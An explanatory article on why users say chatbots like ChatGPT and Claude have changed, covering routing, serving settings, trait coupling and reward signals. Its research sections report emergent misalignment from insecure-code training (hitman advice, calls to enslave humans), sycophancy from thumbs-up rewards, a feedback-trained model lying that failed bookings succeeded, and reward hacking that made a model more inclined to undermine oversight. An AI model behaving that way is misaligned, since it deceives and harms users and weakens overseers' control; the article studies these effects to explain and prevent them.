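# Why users say a language model has changed: explanations other than coupled traits

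## What can change between a model and a complaint about it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most people use one through a chat service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Since at least 2023, users of these services have complained that the model behind them has changed. They say it has become lazier or colder, flatters them more, or can no longer do what it did a few months ago. The technology journalist Andrew Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that within a few weeks Claude had become hard to work with because it misread his intent more often and took ordinary questions for sinister ones.

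When many users say at once that a language model has changed, the company may have trained it to change one trait and altered others along with it. There are several other possible explanations. The company may have rewarded the unwelcome behaviour without meaning to, changed a setting to save money, or introduced a bug. A different model may have answered. Or the model may be the same, and its users may have come to expect more.

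### From the weights to the verdict

The weights are the numbers inside a model that hold what it has learned, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed until the company trains the model again. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company makes a new version of a chat model. Engineers first train the model to imitate a broad set of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. A reward signal can be a check that an answer is correct, or a record of which answers users liked. A company can change the weights without renaming the product. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and shipped five major updates to it in ChatGPT within a year. Such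 an update often includes many small adjustments, which staff test separately and then combine into a single model that they evaluate before launch.

The serving configuration is everything on the company's side, other than the weights, that shapes an answer. It includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which the software places before the user's message. It also includes reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Another part is sampling, in which the software draws each next word using probabilities the model computes, so the same question can get a different answer a minute later. Context handling determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. Numerical precision, meaning how coarsely the machines round their calculations, and the hardware can also affect the text.

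Many services run several models behind a router, software that decides which model answers each message. ChatGPT added one in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the task needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model takes over. OpenAI also keeps training the router on live signals, including how often users switch models by hand, so the mix of models a person gets can change without any change to the models themselves.

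Users rarely suspect that their own messages have changed. Someone who has worked with a chatbot for six months tends to paste in longer files and ask for harder things than in the first week, which may make the answers worse.

Then the user judges the answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, treat this as a comparison between the quality *q* that a person perceives in an answer and the threshold *r* it has to reach. They study a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad, which happens when max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*. For a person with one chatbot, the condition is *q* < *r*. Dissatisfaction can therefore grow because the answers get worse, because *r* rises, or because the person reads more closely and notices more flaws, which lowers *q* even if the text is unchanged. Chen and colleagues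 found evidence that *r* can rise. On pairs of models with fixed versions, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, and the changes in the prompts or the website that they could measure did not account for the rise.

### The same complaint from five places

The table uses the complaint that a model has become lazy as an example. For each of the five points, ordered from the machine to the person, it lists a change that would produce the complaint and the explanation that change belongs to.

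| Point in the chain | How the model could come to seem lazier | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new version of the model favours short, partial answers | Trait coupling, or a new reward signal |
| Serving configuration | The company lowers reasoning effort, or a bug drops part of the conversation | Product and cost decisions, or serving faults |
| Router | A smaller model answers because the user has hit a limit | Routing between models |
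| User's message | The user's project has grown, and each request now asks for more | Changes in the users |
| User's judgement | The user has got used to better answers elsewhere, or misses the old manner | Changes in the users, or attachment to a familiar persona |

A persona is the recognisable manner and character that users attribute to a model. Attachment to a persona doesn't quite fit the table, because a real change, such as the company withdrawing the model, usually prompts the complaint. Attachment offers a reason why people might experience a competent replacement as a loss. Cost decisions don't fit in a single row either, because a company can save money by lowering a setting or by sending more traffic to a small model.

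In a frequently updated product, several of these changes happen close together, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the first quarter of 2026 show. On January 10 the company reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. On January 22 it changed the system prompt that gives GPT-5.2 Instant its default personality, and on February 10 it updated that model to make its tone more measured. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 and the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, and existing GPT-5.1 conversations continued on newer models. From March 18, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead. A subscriber who felt at the end of March that ChatGPT had become colder or less intelligent since Christmas therefore had at least six possible explanations, not counting changes in their own habits.

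The causes can also combine. If a user finds a model's answers only just good enough, a slight drop in quality and a slight rise in the user's standards can together lead to a complaint, even when neither change would have done so alone.

### What counts as trait coupling

Trait coupling occurs when training aimed at one trait also changes another because the two share something inside the model. Nobody targeted the second trait, and no reward signal favoured it. Suppose a company trains a model to write more careful code, and afterwards the model also sounds colder to people who write to it about a divorce. The two traits are coupled if the training contained no such conversations, no score depended on tone, and carefulness and coldness draw on a common feature of the network.

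People easily mistake a behaviour that training rewarded for a coupled one. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, that is, prone to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, after OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Nobody at the company wanted more flattery, but people tend to click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded it. A trait counts as coupled only if training didn't reward it, and being unintended is not enough. A workable test is whether answers with the second trait got higher scores on average during training. If they did, training rewarded that trait, whatever anyone intended.

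Some cases are still unclear. A score that favours short answers also favours answers without pleasantries, so a model trained on it may become brusque. By the criterion just given, that brusqueness is a rewarded behaviour. The case for coupling would be stronger if the model also became brusque in settings where length never affected the score.

A changed instruction can look even more like coupling, because an instruction aimed at one trait can make another worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. The company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter, and the quality of the code fell. The model's weights did not change, so training did not cause the drop.

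Each of these causes needs a different fix. If an instruction causes the problem, the operator can delete it, and the next answer will be free of its effect. If a reward signal causes it, the company has to change the scoring and train the model again. If the cause is coupling, there is no bad reward to remove, so the company has to either return to the old weights and lose the improvement it wanted, or find a way to train the wanted trait without changing the other.

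### Which version is answering

Developers call models by name through a programming interface (API), where providers offer some protection against unannounced changes. A snapshot is a dated version of a model whose weights the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. In 2023, OpenAI illustrated the difference with gpt-4-0314, a snapshot, and gpt-4, an alias for the latest version. A thread on its developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the explanation.

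A model name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for a given name but may change the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. It calls the resulting differences minor, and adds that when a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly, an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

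People who use the app have much less information about what changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tested a range of Claude models through the ordinary web page. It showed neither a permanent version identifier nor controls for fixing the settings, so they recorded the visible model name and the time instead. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every check on one day and failed a security check the next, which they took as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change. Sampling noise would explain the result just as well, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and report elsewhere that identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

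Providers disclose some changes, sometimes late. When OpenAI cut thinking time in January 2026, it also accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, which users had chosen to get longer thinking. OpenAI described the error in an entry dated February 4, the day it restored the setting. The company also says that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify users when it rejects or downgrades a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

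Asking a model why it behaves as it does is a poor way to find out what changed. In November 2026 the startup founder Pietro Schirano accused Claude of undermining AI research at every stage of the work, and said that when he confronted it, it admitted a mistake but explained nothing further. Drew Breunig, another founder, replied that this proves nothing, because chatbots nearly always apologise, even for a correct choice. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, gives both views. Breunig is surely right, because the text a model receives does not normally include last month's settings or the training records, so its confession is not evidence about either.

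Users can therefore be right that something got worse but wrong about what changed. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems", although the models had not caused them. A user who said that spring that the tool had become forgetful was correct, but would have been wrong to add that Anthropic must have retrained the model.

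### The main episodes

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of cases:

- Between March and June 2023 the behaviour of GPT-4 shifted markedly under an unchanged name, according to measurements by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that Chishti and colleagues cite.
- In April 2025 OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later.
- In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with its router, and many ChatGPT users complained that the service had got worse.
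- Also in August 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded some of Claude's answers.
- From August 2025 users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.
- In March and April 2026 three product changes made Claude Code worse while, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes, the weights stayed as they were.
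- In November 2026 users alleged that Claude sabotaged their machine-learning projects, which Anthropic denied, though it conceded that it had placed hidden limits on such work for two days in June, as reported in Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026).

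## The case for coupled traits

People outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't directly check whether two traits of ChatGPT or Claude changed together in an update, because they can't see the training data or the weights. But they can test for coupling in models they train themselves. Researchers make two copies of a finished model, train them on examples that differ in one respect, and test both on something the examples never covered. If the copies behave differently on that test, and the result repeats across several training runs, the difference in the examples caused it.

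Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further to imitate example conversations. This training has no reward signal, so the closest equivalent to a rewarded behaviour is one that the examples show. A second trait therefore counts as coupled if it appears after training even though the examples didn't show it.

### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the experiment closest to what users complain about, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models to sound warmer and measured how often the models got facts wrong. Four have public weights (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b), and the fifth was GPT-4o.

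For training data, the researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), prints the instructions, which required GPT-4o to keep all facts and technical content unchanged while expressing empathy, validating the person's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals to check that this had worked.

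They then trained each model on the rewritten answers for several passes through the data. To score warmth, they used a small language model to compute how much more likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the test questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise across all models and all four tasks was 7.43 points, or about one more wrong answer in every 13 or 14 questions. (The abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse combinations of model and question.) The Oxford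 Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, while a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers also added remarks to the questions, since people often tell a chatbot how they feel or what they already believe. The gap between the warm and original models depended on the remark.

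| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To test whether any extra training would damage a model, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The warm models kept their general abilities. They scored about the same as before on a broad knowledge exam and on school mathematics,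 although the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge exam. They also refused harmful requests as often as before.

Accuracy fell as warmth rose in all five models. A company that checked a friendlier model with the usual exams could miss the loss entirely and leave its users to discover it. The result supports users who say that a model has become friendlier and less reliable, but not those who say that it has become colder and less capable, because the models trained to be cold kept their accuracy.

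It is debatable how much the examples themselves taught the second trait. A check of 50 answers found no new factual errors, so the models' wrong answers to plain medical questions look like genuine coupling. Agreement with a user's mistaken belief is less clear evidence of coupling, because the examples did teach the models to validate feelings, which is fairly close to validating opinions. The study also did not look inside the models, so its explanation of what the two traits share is a reasonable guess. It suggests that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations models learn from.

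### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and others reported a much stranger case of coupling, in which a model trained to write bad code became malicious in conversation. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews that result and adds new experiments. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that the model's answers are harmful or deceptive in ways its makers did not intend.

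The training set consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

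The control experiments narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code, in much the same way, did not become misaligned, so programming examples alone were not to blame.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same broad malice.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, in conversations where the user had asked for it (for a class on security, say), did not become misaligned either.

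The educational control matters most because the answers the model learned to imitate were identical and only the reason for giving them had changed. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the apparent intent of the assistant in the examples. Someone who slips a security hole into a beginner's program without mentioning it is probably not a nice person, and the training seems to have moved the model towards that sort of person in general.

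The 20% figure needs some care because the researchers had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. That is still a notable rate for a model that had been trained only to write code.

### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what insecure code and advice to hire a hitman have in common inside the model. They studied the model's activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text it reads. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network, to break these activations down into features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many features correspond to something a person can name.

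1. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text of the kind GPT-4o had originally learned from.
2. They gave the same 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice, and computed for each feature *i* the change Δ*ᵢ* = (average activation after) − (average activation before).
3. They ranked the features by Δ*ᵢ* and kept about 1,000 of those that had risen most.
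4. They tested whether these features cause the behaviour. To do so they replaced the model's activations *h* with *h* + *αdᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the direction of the feature and *α* sets the strength. This technique is known as steering. A positive *α* should make the normal model misaligned, and a negative one should make the misaligned model behave. Ten features stood out.
5. They read the texts that activated those features most, to find out what the features represent.

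The feature with the strongest effect, which OpenAI's team called a toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows some of these passages, including Second World War airmen laughing about attacks on civilians.

A model trained on a large part of the internet has internal representations of many kinds of people, because it had to predict what each of them would write next. One explanation for coupled traits is that training on bad answers in one field strengthens the representation of somebody who gives bad answers on purpose. That representation isn't specific to the field, so it also shapes the answers to other questions. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or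 start a Ponzi scheme.

Turning down the toxic persona made the model trained on insecure code behave almost normally, but it only partly improved the one trained on bad legal advice. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features become less active in misaligned models, and that re-activating some of them makes the models behave well again. Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise treats the effect as the erosion of earlier safety training. For ordinary complaints, the loss of a good trait may be more relevant than the gain of a bad one, since users rarely report that their chatbot has become malicious.

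Another group, including Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, starts from a named trait instead of searching through millions of features. In 2025 they introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that separate answers showing a trait, such as sycophancy, from answers that don't. Researchers can track how far a model moves along such a direction as they train it. Betley and colleagues report that adding the vector to the activations or subtracting it also changes how misaligned the model becomes. Someone with access to two versions of a model could in principle use these vectors to see whether several traits had shifted at once.

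### Replications and failures

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, though not with every model or every kind of data.

Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and mathematics. Correct advice in those fields did not produce it. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies update their products. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers in a single field. The model became misaligned in other fields too, most strongly in a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some of its written reasoning referred to a "bad boy persona". The scores did not depend on how the model behaved outside the chosen field, so the result meets the definition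 of coupling.

The largest attempt at replication had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one of two. Across all 13 models, the severity of the effect correlated with size (0.67), so it may well matter more for the large models behind commercial products than for the small ones academics can afford to train.

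Weak results from small models fit this pattern. The literature survey in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Dickson (2025) trained nine open models on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the training. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate. Betley and colleagues also found more misalignment when the question resembled the training examples in form.

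The subject of the training data matters at least as much. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 of the models they trained became misaligned. This is less surprising given that their test also covers safety and harm, where a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will do badly. Seven of the 12 also got worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

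Studies disagree about when misalignment appears during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment from insecure code arrived late, after the models had learned 93% of the task on average. Stopping early avoided it in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had tracked a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and concluded that the skill and the misalignment are too intertwined for early stopping to work. Schreiber and Goldstein's larger sample favours their conclusion, at least for code. With medical advice, they too found that misalignment came early, and no stopping point that avoided it preserved 90% of the skill. So a careful company can sometimes avoid coupling by training the trait it wants and stopping before the other one appears.

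### From a fine-tune to a product update

These experiments make coupling a plausible explanation for some complaints. They show that a modest amount of training can change behaviour in conversations unlike any in the training data. The warmth study used fewer than 4,000 rewritten answers, none of them harmful, and companies do adjust the tone of their chatbots. The effects also may not show up in standard tests. A large update contains many small adjustments, and each could change a trait that the developers didn't intend to change.

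Studies also report milder side effects of training. Kaplan cites Nghiem and others (2026), who found that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy. He also cites MacDiarmid and others (2025), whose model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then behaved worse on six unrelated tests, including tests of sabotage. Wang and colleagues found a more limited effect from similar cheating, which made their model more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight but not generally malicious.

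However, the results are very hard to apply to ChatGPT or Claude. In the laboratory, researchers choose the data and change one thing while keeping everything else constant. A product update combines new data, new reward signals and fixes for earlier faults, usually with a new system prompt. If the updated model flatters more, there is no comparison model that received every change except the suspected one. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is uncertain how the trade-off will appear in deployed systems, where companies use more elaborate training.

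The mixture of training data in a commercial update may also weaken the effect. In the original experiment, every example was bad. Betley and colleagues, citing work at OpenAI, report that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment emerged. The misalignment is also easy to reverse. OpenAI reduced it to zero in the misaligned GPT-4o with just 120 examples of secure code. A commercial update contains vastly more good examples, so it is unlikely to cause dramatic emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found that data written by people had a weaker effect than data written by another model. It produced broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These objections apply less to the warmth result, because its training data were ordinary conversations, but nobody has shown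 how well that effect persists through a full commercial training run.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer one example from a deployed product, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It's a poor example of coupling because training probably rewarded the model's flattery. The evidence is also weak for the traits that users mention most. None of these experiments measured laziness, and none found that a model became colder as a side effect of training for something else. Explaining those complaints by coupling means extrapolating from warmth, truthfulness and malice to traits that may behave differently.

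### What coupling predicts

If coupling is behind a complaint, four things should be true.

- The shift is in the weights. It arrives with a new version of the model, and an older snapshot, where one is still available, keeps the old behaviour. Restoring an earlier system prompt does not undo the change in the weights, although a new instruction might hide it.
- The shift appears under identical settings. Someone who sends the same questions to the old and the new version, with the same system prompt, reasoning effort and sampling, still finds a difference larger than the noise between two samples from one unchanged model. The questions should resemble the conversations that prompted the complaint, because the effect can depend on the form of the question.
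- The shift reaches behaviour that nobody rewarded. It shows up in settings far from the ones the company was working on, as when training on car advice altered the answers to a question about money.
- The shift grows with the amount of training. Copies of the model saved along the way should show it increasing, perhaps after a stretch in which nothing happens. In the insecure-code experiments of Betley and colleagues, the secure and insecure models began to diverge after about 40 training steps, and the insecure one then drifted steadily further. Users would see none of this gradual movement, because they only receive the finished version.

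The settings must be identical because a system prompt alone can make a model warmer and less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues also used the system prompt to tell three of the models to be warm. Accuracy fell again, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than with training, with losses of up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when the user stated a wrong belief. A company could therefore change its chatbot in this way in an afternoon, without training anything.

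A trait that was rewarded directly would also be in the weights, persist under identical settings and grow with training. Coupling predicts changes in behaviour that training didn't reward, and only this prediction distinguishes it from a bad reward signal. Testing it properly requires knowing what the company's training data contained and what its reward signals scored.

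## New reward signals: the model did what it was rewarded for

A company can change a model's manner by changing what it rewards. If a new reward signal favours flattering answers, the next version of the model will flatter more, even without any coupling between traits. This explanation requires evidence that flattering answers scored higher. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case, because the company wrote two accounts of it and many employees later talked to reporters.

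### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. A week later, it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. These included better use of user feedback, fresher data, and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. There was a decent argument for it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal measures.

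Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that could affect the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

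*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of that decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The company still chose HH, based on the metrics.

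The public reaction was much worse than the A/B test had suggested. Users complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

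OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account published that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The longer account of May 2 is more cautious, offering an early assessment that each change may have played a part. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

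The two posts differ slightly on what was new. According to the first, OpenAI regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models, while the second describes an additional signal built from those clicks. So it isn't clear whether the update used the clicks in a new way or just gave them more influence.

### How the balance can tip

A made-up example shows how an extra signal can turn a model towards flattery even when the old signal still favours honesty. The numbers are invented. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and the model can write an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Let *w* be the weight on thumbs and 1 − *w* the weight on the primary signal. The total scores are then

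honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer gets the higher reward when 0.6 + 0.3*w* > 0.8 − 0.4*w*, or *w* > 2/7 (about 0.29). Below that weight, training still favours the honest answer, but by less as *w* grows.

The same example shows how changes that pass testing separately can fail when combined. Suppose a second change makes the primary signal slightly worse at detecting flattery, raising the flattering answer's score on that signal from 0.6 to 0.7.

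| Weight on thumbs | Flattering answer's primary score | Honest total | Flattering total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Starting from the first row, an engineer who raised the weight or blurred the primary signal would still see the honest answer score higher, and would find the flattering answer ahead only by testing both changes together. This is roughly what OpenAI says happened, though it has published no weights or scores.

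A higher score for flattery makes the model flatter users more often, but not every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how much the behaviour changes in an idealised version of the training. If π₀(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* before training and *r*(*y*) is the answer's score, the probability afterwards is proportional to π₀(*y*)·e^(β*r*(*y*)), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With only two possible answers, one flattering and one not, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(β × score gap). With the gap of 0.02 in the last row of the table, and starting from even odds, a β of 10 would raise the chance of flattery to about 55%, and a β of 50 would raise it to about 73%. A tiny difference in score can therefore noticeably change the model's manner if the company trains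 hard enough.

Their analysis also implies that training has little flattery to amplify if the model almost never flattered beforehand, and that under strong training, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase flattery even on a question where honest answers score better on average.

### Do people reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma and others (2023), is the classic study of whether real feedback favours flattery. According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

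Shapira and colleagues then tested reward models, networks that companies train on people's choices between answers and then use to score new ones. They took factual questions in which a user also stated a mistaken belief or challenged a correct answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and had public reward models score them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average score.

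They also checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. For each question they drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction had. The effect of the same procedure therefore depended on what the reward favoured, which is good evidence for the direct explanation. Correction scored higher on most of the questions, so learned rewards don't always favour agreement.

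Newer work from Meta suggests that people's preference for agreeable answers is weaker than it seemed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable each answer was in three large collections of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

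The most relevant collection for April 2025 is Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, because it most resembles ChatGPT's thumbs data. When those users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of the agreeing answer was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values, the gap on such claims was −2.3 points. How much people prefer agreement seems to depend heavily on who is judging and in what role.

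This may be partly explained by a conjecture from Shapira and colleagues, who suspect that rewards encourage sycophancy more when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, because that person may share the answer's mistake. ChatGPT users who click thumbs up or down are always judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but it is a good reason to be more suspicious of product feedback than of ratings from independent judges.

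### Training models on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the cycle.

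Within a few cycles, the model learned to do things its safety training had discouraged. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence when those users rewarded encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked being told about it. In political conversations, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

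In another version of the drugs-and-violence setting, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from what it knew about their character, encouraged them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy, the trained models often scored about the same as before. This makes OpenAI's experience easier to understand, because a model can do well on offline evaluations even if it has learned to flatter people who like flattery.

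Obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant no longer lied about its bookings but began talking users out of booking.

These results show what such training can do, but they don't measure how often it happens. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that one of their settings was unrealistic. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe something much closer to a real product update in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They worked at Meta and used the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one.

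The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They used it, together with reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a Llama model. They varied only the weight on hearts, keeping the other two weights at 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested three versions with real users, who sent each one at least a million messages.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
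|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

This is the closest case to the invented example that involves real users. As the weight on hearts increased, users gave more hearts, the tone became more cheerful, and the answers scored lower on the helpfulness model. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

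The goodbyes are an example of a model doing what it was rewarded for. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye to users who hadn't finished. Both of the models that Meta trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Both changes came from the reward for hearts, although a user might well have called the models cheerful but lazy and suspected that the company had made them lazy to save money.

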